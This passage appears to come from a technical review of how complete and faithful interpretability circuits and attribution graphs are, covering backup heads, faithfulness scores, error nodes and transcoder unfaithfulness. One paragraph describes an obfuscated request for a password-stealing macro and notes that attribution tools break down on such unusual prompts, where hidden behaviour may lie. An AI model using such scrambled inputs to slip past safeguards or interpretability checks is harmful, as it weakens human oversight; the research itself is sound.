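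However, the heads in a large group of similar heads may each supply part of the answer rather than serve as backups for one another. In the language model Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found about 90 "reader" heads that look up the labels of similar examples in the prompt. Ablating any one of them lowered the margin between the right and wrong labels by at most 0.09 nats, while ablating twenty lowered it by 0.74. No head wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needed at least seven heads. The readers were also not interchangeable. After ablating seventeen of the twenty, they amplified the other three fourfold, which recovered about half of the lost margin on one kind of label and much less on the other.

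It is debatable whether a model "uses" a head that stays idle unless another one fails. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 completed a particular sentence could reasonably leave such heads out of the circuit. But someone who plans to disable a behaviour by ablating its circuit needs to include them, or the behaviour may survive.

### Separating backups from necessary parts

Chen and colleagues find backups by combining two kinds of intervention. Noising starts from an ordinary run of the model and replaces one part's activity with its activity from a run on an altered input. Denoising starts from the run on the altered input and restores one part's original activity. If the parts are two switches, A and B, noising turns one off when both are on, and denoising turns one on when both are off. The table shows how the output changes, including for an additive model whose output is A + B.

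| Intervention | AND model | OR model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising: turn one switch off | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Denoising: turn one switch on | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND arrangement, and one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR arrangement. If both interventions have an effect, the connection is additive. This classification requires the noising and denoising searches to return circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain additive connections that the denoising search missed, and these will be misclassified as AND connections.

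Chen and colleagues tested the classification on GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task, by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one in AND arrangements, but much more in additive ones. Removing one OR connection had little effect, although this partly repeats the noising test that had classified it as OR.

Most discovery methods use only noising and also favor small circuits, which works against completeness. A circuit needs only one connection from each OR arrangement to get a perfect faithfulness score, so a search for small circuits tends to discard the others. Methods that rank connections by their gradients miss all the connections in an OR arrangement, because the gradient is zero when either path is enough. A search that removes connections one by one drops the first backup it checks and keeps the other, which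 is now essential, so the result can depend on the order of the search.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this kind of variation when they extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for a task that involved copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with rare tokens had different connections from those found with common ones, and repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits. Yet connections found only with one group of tokens generally helped with the others too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the searches sample from a family of interchangeable circuits. When the differing connections are backups for one another, each circuit leaves some of them out.

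Combining noising and denoising may still miss backup heads like those in GPT-2. Denoising restores a head's activity from the ordinary run. If the head was inactive in that run, restoring its activity changes little, so the test may not reveal that the head would take over if others failed.

### How far the scores can be trusted

All these criteria depend on running the model with some parts ablated, and the ablation method affects the score. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and others that found this for faithfulness scores. Gao and Gao ran into the problem in their first test, when they accidentally mixed prompts with different pairs of labels while calculating replacement values. This kind of mistake moved the results by up to a nat, about as much as the margin they were trying to explain.

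The score also depends on what researchers count as part of the circuit. Many studies identify specific connections but then keep every outgoing connection of the components involved. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. In such cases, most of the accuracy comes from connections that aren't part of the explanation.

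Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the faithfulness score at least identifies the better of two circuits. They ran four automatic discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They also measured behaviour on new prompts, by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for one task, a valid answer. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on behaviour.

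The average loss in those pairs was small, at 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points. These results are for resampling, which replaces ablated activity with activity from another prompt. When Geng and colleagues calculated the faithfulness score using zeros instead, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose to 38–44%, and the average loss for one method reached 11.75 points.

The behavioural measure also involves running the isolated circuit under resampling, so it is not an independent check on the mechanism. Some disagreement between the two measures is unavoidable, because a tiny change in probability can flip a close decision while a large one may leave a clear decision unchanged. But Geng and colleagues also tested ten small models with known circuits, and in some cases an altered circuit got a higher faithfulness score than the true one while reproducing much less of the model's behaviour. Comparisons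 between a known circuit and an altered one were wrong at most 9.3% of the time with resampling, but up to 77% with zeros.

Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to the unusual conditions that ablation creates. The remaining components still receive signals from the ablated ones, and false signals disrupt some circuits more than others. In 100 wrongly ranked pairs, the researchers restored some of the model's real signals without changing the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so the experiment shows that surrounding signals can determine a ranking, but not how often they do.

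Wang and colleagues compare the circuit's average margin with the model's, so a circuit that is too confident on some sentences and not confident enough on others could match perfectly. The result also holds only for the kind of sentence they tested. When they added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, GPT-2 itself gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. They designed this test using their knowledge of the circuit, but some heads behaved in ways their analysis didn't cover.

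### Scores above 1

A circuit that omits components opposing the right answer can outperform the model it came from. Suppose a model's output is A − 0.5 × B, where A and B are switches that equal 1 when on. With both on, the model outputs 0.5, but a circuit with only A outputs 1, so its faithfulness score (the circuit's output divided by the model's) is 2.

The omitted components may have a purpose. Gao and Gao found 24 heads in Qwen3-4B that push against the most recent label. Ablating them nearly tripled the margin on average, but also biased the model towards whichever label came last. A circuit without these heads would score higher but give a worse account of how the model avoids that bias.

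Gao and Gao claim to have found a complete circuit, but they tested it only at the last position of the prompt, with earlier positions running as usual. A circuit of 79 of the model's 1,152 heads kept about 60% of the margin. Under resampling, it kept 49% for symbol labels such as "foo" and 59% for rare words. They then added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". With all 189 heads, the margin exceeded the intact model's by 0.89 nats for symbols and 1.26 nats for rare words.

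Gao and Gao consider the circuit complete within the layers where most of the lookup happens, because the heads it leaves out of those layers no longer help the answer. But the intact model's margin on symbols was only 0.55 nats. By Wang and colleagues' criterion, which penalises a gap in either direction, the 79-head circuit matches the model more closely, with a gap of 0.28 nats against 0.89 for the larger circuit. The larger circuit includes more of the heads that support the answer but still lacks many that oppose it.

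Completeness also depends on the prompts. On prompts with symbol labels, the additional 110 heads attended to the same places but barely affected the answer. On prompts with meaningful labels, the circuit Gao and Gao had before adding these heads kept only about a quarter of what the examples in the prompt contributed to the margin.

### A model built for checking circuits

Researchers can test a circuit more thoroughly in a model whose parts are easier to understand. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at each token, which encourages every neuron to specialise. A separate language model wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict when each one would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with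 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits of up to 50 neurons that explained the next word in 16 prompts. The faithfulness score was the probability of that word with only the circuit's neurons active, divided by its probability in the full model. They also removed the circuit and measured what share of the word's probability remained. A median of 12 neurons was enough for a faithfulness score of 0.95, but the share that remained after removal varied widely.

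| Predicted word | Neurons needed for a faithfulness score of 0.95 | Share surviving removal of those neurons | Neurons needed to cut the surviving share to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cry | 15 | 0.01 | 3 |
| table | 19 | 0.01 | 4 |
| eat | 11 | 0.20 | 11 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.61 | 37 |
| read | 10 | 0.60 | More than 50 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.91 | More than 50 |

After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were almost enough to reproduce the prediction "mirror". Removing them left 91% of the probability intact, so the model could also produce the word without them. With 20 neurons, the faithfulness score was 1.00, but removing them still left 63% of the probability. A researcher who looked only at the faithfulness score would have stopped at three neurons and missed most of what supported the prediction. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect on a different prediction,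 "eat".

"Cry" and "table" show the opposite pattern, which resembles the AND model. Removing three or four neurons was enough to destroy the prediction, but reproducing it took 15 or more. The circuits include only MLP neurons, and the attention heads keep running outside them, so the circuits omit part of what the model uses even where both numbers look good.

Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to check whether SAEs and transcoders find a layer's real parts. The model's MLP output is always a sum of eight known directions, so an SAE could in principle recover them exactly. They gave both methods the right number of features and the right sparsity. The cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest feature averaged 0.47 for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder. A circuit built from SAE features could therefore pass every completeness test and still contain the wrong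 parts. The transcoder's advantage persisted when they changed the sparsity level and the type of sparsity rule.

They also trained an ordinary MLP with an eighth as many neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the smaller MLP mixed about 150 of the original neurons, and each original neuron was spread over about 20 of the new ones. If ordinary language models mix concepts in a similar way, their neuron circuits will tend to be larger and harder to read.

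### The cost in size and readability

Neuron circuits in ordinary models can be fairly small. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". In two tests that take little compute, about 200 MLP neurons by themselves preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing them eliminated almost all of it.

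Arora and colleagues built circuits from MLP neurons. Earlier researchers had used the values an MLP adds to the residual stream, which produced circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons by relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. With these two changes, their circuits were about as small as those made from SAE features and had no reconstruction error.

A list of 200 neurons does not show how they work together. When Arora and colleagues also looked for the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness score of just over 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

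Arora and colleagues' account of a geography question shows that making a circuit readable can make it less complete. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search found 257 important neurons. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the groups do roughly what their labels suggest, but the readable account leaves out more than nine tenths of the neurons the search found.

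Wang and colleagues also enlarged their circuit to make it complete. Ten of its 26 heads are either backups or heads that make the correct name less likely. These ten make it harder to follow the basic explanation, that the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one. Leaving them out would shorten the explanation, but it would wrongly suggest that ablating the three main copying heads stops the model from doing the task.

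### What a proof adds

Ordinary tests compare a circuit with the model on a limited number of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used mathematical proof instead for small image models. They combined the circuit and the model into one larger network, then used verification software to prove that the two outputs could never differ by more than a set amount, even if every pixel changed slightly. A separate guarantee requires the circuit to match the model on chosen images for all values of the ablated parts that inputs in a specified range can produce.

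Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed ordinary tests on sampled inputs, depending on the dataset, matched the model throughout the region around those inputs. The circuits found with the proof-based method all matched it by construction, and they were only slightly larger. For one image classifier, the average size rose from 16.5 to 19.2 components. The proof-based search took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit instead of less than a second.

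Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Suppose a circuit has three parts that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and combines them so that two equal signals cancel, leaving x₂. Removing either copy of x₁ changes the result, so each part looks necessary, but removing both copies leaves the result correct. So checking parts one at a time can leave unnecessary ones in the circuit. This cannot happen if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They prove that their two guarantees together have this property under certain conditions. Average performance in language models does not have it, because adding a head that pushes the output away from the right answer can lower performance.

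These guarantees do not establish completeness. Suppose both switches in the OR model copy the same input. A circuit with only A, and with B fixed at 0, matches the model on every possible input, so a proof of agreement would succeed even though B is missing. The guarantee about ablated parts can reject this circuit, because fixing B at 1 would give the wrong output when the input is 0. But neither guarantee involves damaging the circuit, so a backup that activates only after such damage can go undetected. Proving completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense would require repeating the comparison for every subset of the circuit, and current verification software already has difficulty with a single comparison in large models.

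## What happens when the unexplained part is written into the explanation?

Circuits made of neurons have no reconstruction error but are hard to read. Using features instead makes circuits easier to read, but leaves part of each activation unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, builds circuits from features and adds the unexplained part as a separate item. With that item included, every activation exactly matches the original model's on the prompt under study.

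The result is an attribution graph, which traces how the tokens of one prompt lead to the next token. In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions. These feed into features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

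### Replacing the MLPs

Circuit tracing starts with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary, or per-layer, transcoder stands in for a single MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l is

ŷₗ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_{k→l} aₖ

where aₖ lists the strengths of the features in layer k, and W_{k→l} holds the directions that those features add to the output of layer l.

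Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

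Substituting these predictions for the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. The largest version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. But the error of 11.5% per layer also compounds, because each layer's error changes the input to the next layer's features, which were trained only on the original model's activations.

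### Making every activation match

To study a single prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record, for every layer and token, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They add these differences back as constants, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. All activations and logits then match those of the original model.

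This match follows from the definition of the error. If an MLP's true output is y and the prediction is ŷ, the error is y − ŷ, and adding it to ŷ always gives y. For a true output of 10, a good transcoder might predict 9 and need an error term of 1, while an untrained one might predict 0 and need an error term of 10. Both local replacement models would match the original perfectly. Of the two results, only the 50% agreement without error terms is evidence about the transcoder's quality.

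As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the two models behave identically only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. If the true output on another prompt is 4 and the transcoder predicts 5, adding the error of 1 from the original prompt gives 6. An exact match on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the two models would respond alike if someone altered their activations.

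Marks and others had already used error terms in sparse feature circuits, which they built from SAE features to study behaviours such as subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski credit Marks and others with holding the reconstruction error constant while calculating attributions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of Anthropic's method, that the gradient methods of the earlier work only estimate how strongly one feature affects another. With transcoders in place of MLPs, and attention and normalisation fixed, researchers can calculate the direct effects exactly.

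They can do so because the only non-linear step left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a plain sum. The graph has nodes for tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs, and the connection from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_{s→t} = aₛ w_{s→t}

where aₛ is the strength of the source and w_{s→t} combines all the direct routes between the two. Adding up these weights gives the target's input. If a feature receives 3 and 2 from two earlier features and 1 from an error node, its input is 6. Conservation therefore holds at every node in the graph, as it does at every layer in layer-wise relevance propagation.

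In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. The contributions they compute sum exactly to a feature's input, apart from a constant made up mostly of biases. They also store a correction for the rounding differences that arise when they recalculate attention. As they acknowledge, the total is exact by construction, and a gap appears only after they remove connections to shrink the graph.

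### Two scores for the error nodes

Since the total always balances, Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of each connection's weight and divide it by the total for all connections into the same node. The shares coming into each node then add up to 1. To find one node's influence on another, they multiply the shares along each path between them and add up the paths. If Â is the table of shares, the table of influences is

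B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

where the first term covers paths of one step, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on.

Tokens and error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from tokens and passes only through features on the way. The completeness score gives partial credit. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it, it is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the two scores as

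replacement = Σₑ B(t, e)

completeness = Σᵥ B(t, v) fᵥ / Σᵥ B(t, v)

where t is the output, e runs over the tokens, and v runs over the features and the output. The fraction of v's direct input that doesn't come from errors is fᵥ, and the output has a weight of 1.

Suppose the output draws 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature draws 0.6 from a token and 0.4 from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and a fraction of 0.8, and the feature has a weight of 0.8 and a fraction of 0.6:

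completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.28 / 1.8 ≈ 0.71

More than half of the influence in this graph starts at error nodes, yet the completeness score is 0.71. The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows as paths get longer. If every node got 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from error nodes, the completeness score would be 0.8 for a chain of any length, but the replacement score would be 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

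This probably explains much of the difference between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. The table shows Ameisen and colleagues' scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Both sets of transcoders had 10 million features.

| Transcoders | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
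| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On another prompt, the capital analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Per-layer transcoders often represent the same concept in several layers. One per-layer path of length 7 consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. A shorter path has fewer steps where errors can occur, but it may not be the path the model takes.

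Using absolute values also affects the scores. Suppose a feature receives +6 and −4 from two other features and +2 from an error node. Its net input is 4, and the error node supplies half of that. But the scores count 10 of the 12 units of absolute incoming weight, or 83%, as explained.

Despite its name, the completeness score does not measure circuit completeness. An attribution graph describes one ordinary run of the model, so a graph with a perfect score may omit a backup mechanism that would take over only if another part of the model were damaged.

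### Making the graph readable

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the most influential nodes, which account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections. They chose these thresholds by hand.

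The recalculated scores count the removed nodes as errors. The table shows the effect on the graph for another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowers the score by a third. Researchers can recover this loss by putting nodes back and reading more of them, but they cannot recover reconstruction error this way. Mazur and colleagues separate the two kinds of loss by listing features they have not traced apart from whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Their graphs for image features had a median of about 10,000 nodes. Merging nodes that represented the same feature at different places in the image left 900 to 1,000.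 Removing the least influential of these reduced the number by another factor of 2.4 and raised the average relative error in the sum by about four percentage points.

Ameisen and colleagues explain their findings with even smaller diagrams. They group features with similar roles by hand, such as three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. They deliberately do not score these diagrams. The 0.70 in the table therefore applies to a graph of 55 nodes, and it is unknown how much of the computation a diagram with a handful of labelled boxes captures.

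### When the prompt is mostly error nodes

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user sends a request with scrambled letters and misplaced capitals, asking for a macro that would steal passwords. The model refuses. The attribution graph includes features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what activated the refusal features. They suggest that the transcoder does badly here because the text is so unlike its usual input. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for hidden behaviour, which may appear only on unusual prompts.

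The sums in this graph still balance, but the error nodes at least make the gap obvious. Each one records the layer and token where something is missing and how much the missing part contributed. An explanation that has to attribute the whole output to the inputs or features has nowhere to record this information.

The AND model, which outputs 1 only if two switches are both on, shows the difference. Suppose an MLP inside a larger model computes this output and the transcoder has no feature for it. With both switches on, the MLP outputs 1 and the transcoder predicts 0, so the error node contributes 1 and the replacement score is 0. Shapley values give each switch 0.5. Both explanations sum to 1. From the Shapley values, a reader can tell which inputs are involved but not that the interaction between them is missing. The error node shows which MLP is unexplained, but it doesn't connect the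 output to the switches.

The graph can't show what caused an error node, because error nodes have no inputs. In the original model, the part that the transcoder missed depends on the prompt just as the features do, so treating it as a starting point cuts off every path that runs through it. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may be missing important mechanisms when much of its influence starts at error nodes.

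Scaling up the features' contributions to cover the total would remove the error nodes, but as with any rescaled scores, this would only hide the part that the features don't explain.

### Gaps that the scores do not count

Error nodes record only what the transcoder failed to rebuild. Attention has no transcoder in the original method, and its patterns enter the calculation as fixed numbers. A graph can therefore leave out the decisive step in a computation without lowering its completeness or replacement score.

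Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers use the term "induction" for this kind of copying from earlier text. The attribution graph has strong connections from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but a reader could have guessed from the prompt that the name came from there. The graph doesn't explain the harder part, why attention went to that word and no other, because it is built with the attention pattern already given.

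The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where 1945 was option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the "B" option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In the first acronym example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. They found many prompts for which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

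Achtibat and colleagues made the same objection to Ali and colleagues' method, which also fixes the attention weights. If a head's attention weight is 0.9 and the information it carries is worth 10, the graph attributes the whole contribution of 9 to the information. It doesn't show that the contribution would have been only 1 if the weight had been 0.1.

The graph also omits inactive features, because they contribute zero to every sum, even when their inactivity is what matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. To explain an invented answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", which required them to suspect beforehand that such features were involved.

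The choice of test prompts can hide these gaps further. Zhuo and colleagues evaluated their transcoders only on prompts whose next token had not already appeared in the text. This avoids trivial cases but also excludes every prompt like the one about Aunt Sally.

### Adding attention to the graph

In July 2025, the Anthropic team published a way to explain the attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the raw score that a head gives to a pair of positions before softmax. The query position receives information and the key position supplies it. If q and k are the residual streams at the two positions, the score is

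s = qᵀ W k

where W is a fixed table of weights for that head. They use SAEs to write q and k as sums of features plus a bias and an error, and then multiply out the product. Each feature on the query side forms one term with each feature on the key side, and all the terms add up to the score.

This is another exact sum that includes an error, and multiplication increases the share of the total that involves error. Suppose q and k are single numbers and W is 1. If q is 4 (3 from features and 1 from error) and k is 5 (4 from features and 1 from error), the score is 4 × 5 = 20. Only 3 × 4 = 12 of that comes from features alone. The remaining 8, or 40% of the score, involves error, although error makes up only 25% of q and 20% of k.

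Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which attention heads carried each connection in the graph. With transcoders, a connection can skip many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers skipped. They therefore placed SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connected only features in neighbouring layers. They had tried two other designs, but in both, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. In the design they chose, however, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

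The new graphs filled in the missing steps in both examples. In the sentence about Aunt Sally, one group of heads copies information about "Aunt" to the next word, so that "Sally" carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it is a name and, separately, because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of the relevant heads, which were between 3% and 10% of the total. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

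They think they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. When they held the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark an option as correct. The researchers checked this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C. The method also helped with a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). The older graph connected features for smallness to features for largeness but did not show why the meaning reversed. Kamath and colleagues traced these connections to a limited set of heads that responded to features for "opposite". When they suppressed those features, the model began to predict French synonyms of "petit".

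These explanations are still partial. Softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to one word because another scored low. The researchers have to look for such cases by hand. In the Aunt Sally example, they also left out the effect of word position, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

### Higher scores since 2025

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models. Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer transcoders on the larger Qwen3-8B that differ in how they choose active features, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts.

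| How the transcoder chooses active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Strongest features, same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest features across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
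| Strongest features across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last method, which Zhuo and colleagues propose, has both the lowest error and the highest scores. But the transcoder with the worst reconstruction came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Score comparisons are therefore hard to interpret unless the transcoders have similar numbers of active features.

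The unexplained share of the variance also differs widely between layers, which the averages don't show. When every layer had the same number of active features, that share was more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36, compared with less than 4% in the last layer. The new method lowered it in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found that middle layers tend to contain the more abstract features, so the transcoder may do worst in the layers where readers most need help.

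Scores can also rise without any improvement in the features. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores increased with conversation length across 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. It is not clear why. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or the tokens may account for less of the total influence.

High agreement between the replacement model and the original also does not ensure that the graphs lead to features that matter. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* that a replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B matched the original's most likely token 98.7% of the time. Such figures are comparable only when researchers use similar prompts and the same rule about error terms, since including every error term guarantees a match. Mao and colleagues then traced the features involved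 when the model extracts facts from a conversation or answers questions from stored facts. Ablating the ten main features for either job had no detectably greater effect than ablating random ones. They conclude that the model is too small to have distinct circuits for these jobs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph can get a perfect replacement score of 1.0 without a transcoder if it includes every neuron in the model's own MLPs, because nothing is left for the error nodes. Such a graph only redraws the original model and doesn't make it easier to understand. Transcoders are useful because they reach a fairly high score with far fewer active parts. Graphs with only the most active neurons scored lower than those from the best transcoders, but they still led the researchers to interpretable neurons, including one that responds to words such as "apology".

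## Can an explanation that reproduces the model describe the wrong mechanism?

An attribution graph describes how a transcoder computes the output, which may differ from how the original model computes it. Similarly, one program might sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, while another might split the list in half, sort each half and merge the results. Both return the same list, so you can't tell from the output which method produced it. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it matches the model's steps as well as its output.

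Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the original model's, and could fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. They try to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer's MLP output, not just the final prediction. Neither measure guarantees that the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model, so they also test this experimentally.

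Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations at one place contain, whereas a transcoder replaces a computation and may carry it out differently. Requiring transcoders to match the model at every layer limits how far their mechanism can diverge from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program. But Olah found that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a single layer.

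### A feature that memorises an example

Olah's original network calculates the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons for each input xᵢ:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For an input of −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network on lists of random numbers between −1 and 1, some of them set to zero. The transcoder recovered the original neurons almost exactly.

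Olah then repeated one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. In one experiment it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which adds

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are learned constants. If λ is 1 and b is 2, the feature has a strength of 3 − 2 = 1 on the repeated example and outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is the right answer. The original network has nothing like this feature. It handles the three inputs separately and treats p like any other list.

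The sparsity penalty favours the substitute because it uses one active feature on p, while the original method uses three. The transcoder's ordinary features for those three inputs shifted so that they stayed off when p appeared. Both methods give the right output for p, so the reconstruction error does not penalise the wrong one. Whether memorising features formed depended on the product of the example's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

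A transcoder feature that encodes a memorised example can accurately describe the model, because language models do memorise some of their training data. But the feature alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the example or only the transcoder did.

A small change to the input distinguishes the two. If the first number in p falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). If only the memorising feature is active, its strength falls to 0.9 and the outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian is a table of how sensitive each output is to each input. For the first three inputs and outputs, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on the corresponding input. In the transcoder's Jacobian, all nine of these entries are 1.

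Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for such differences to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 in the example. Calculating full Jacobians for a real layer would take too much computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results. If each entry of the vector is randomly +1 or −1, the squared difference between the results in the example is 12 for a quarter of the possible vectors and 4 for the others. The average is 6, which matches the exact value.

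Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the results as preliminary and describes two difficulties. A transcoder could match the Jacobian by using spurious features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the derivatives strongly but are barely active and so add little to an L1 penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Models probably spread each concept over several neurons that also represent other things, so a real Jacobian contains many small effects unrelated to the concept in use.

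### When two steps become one

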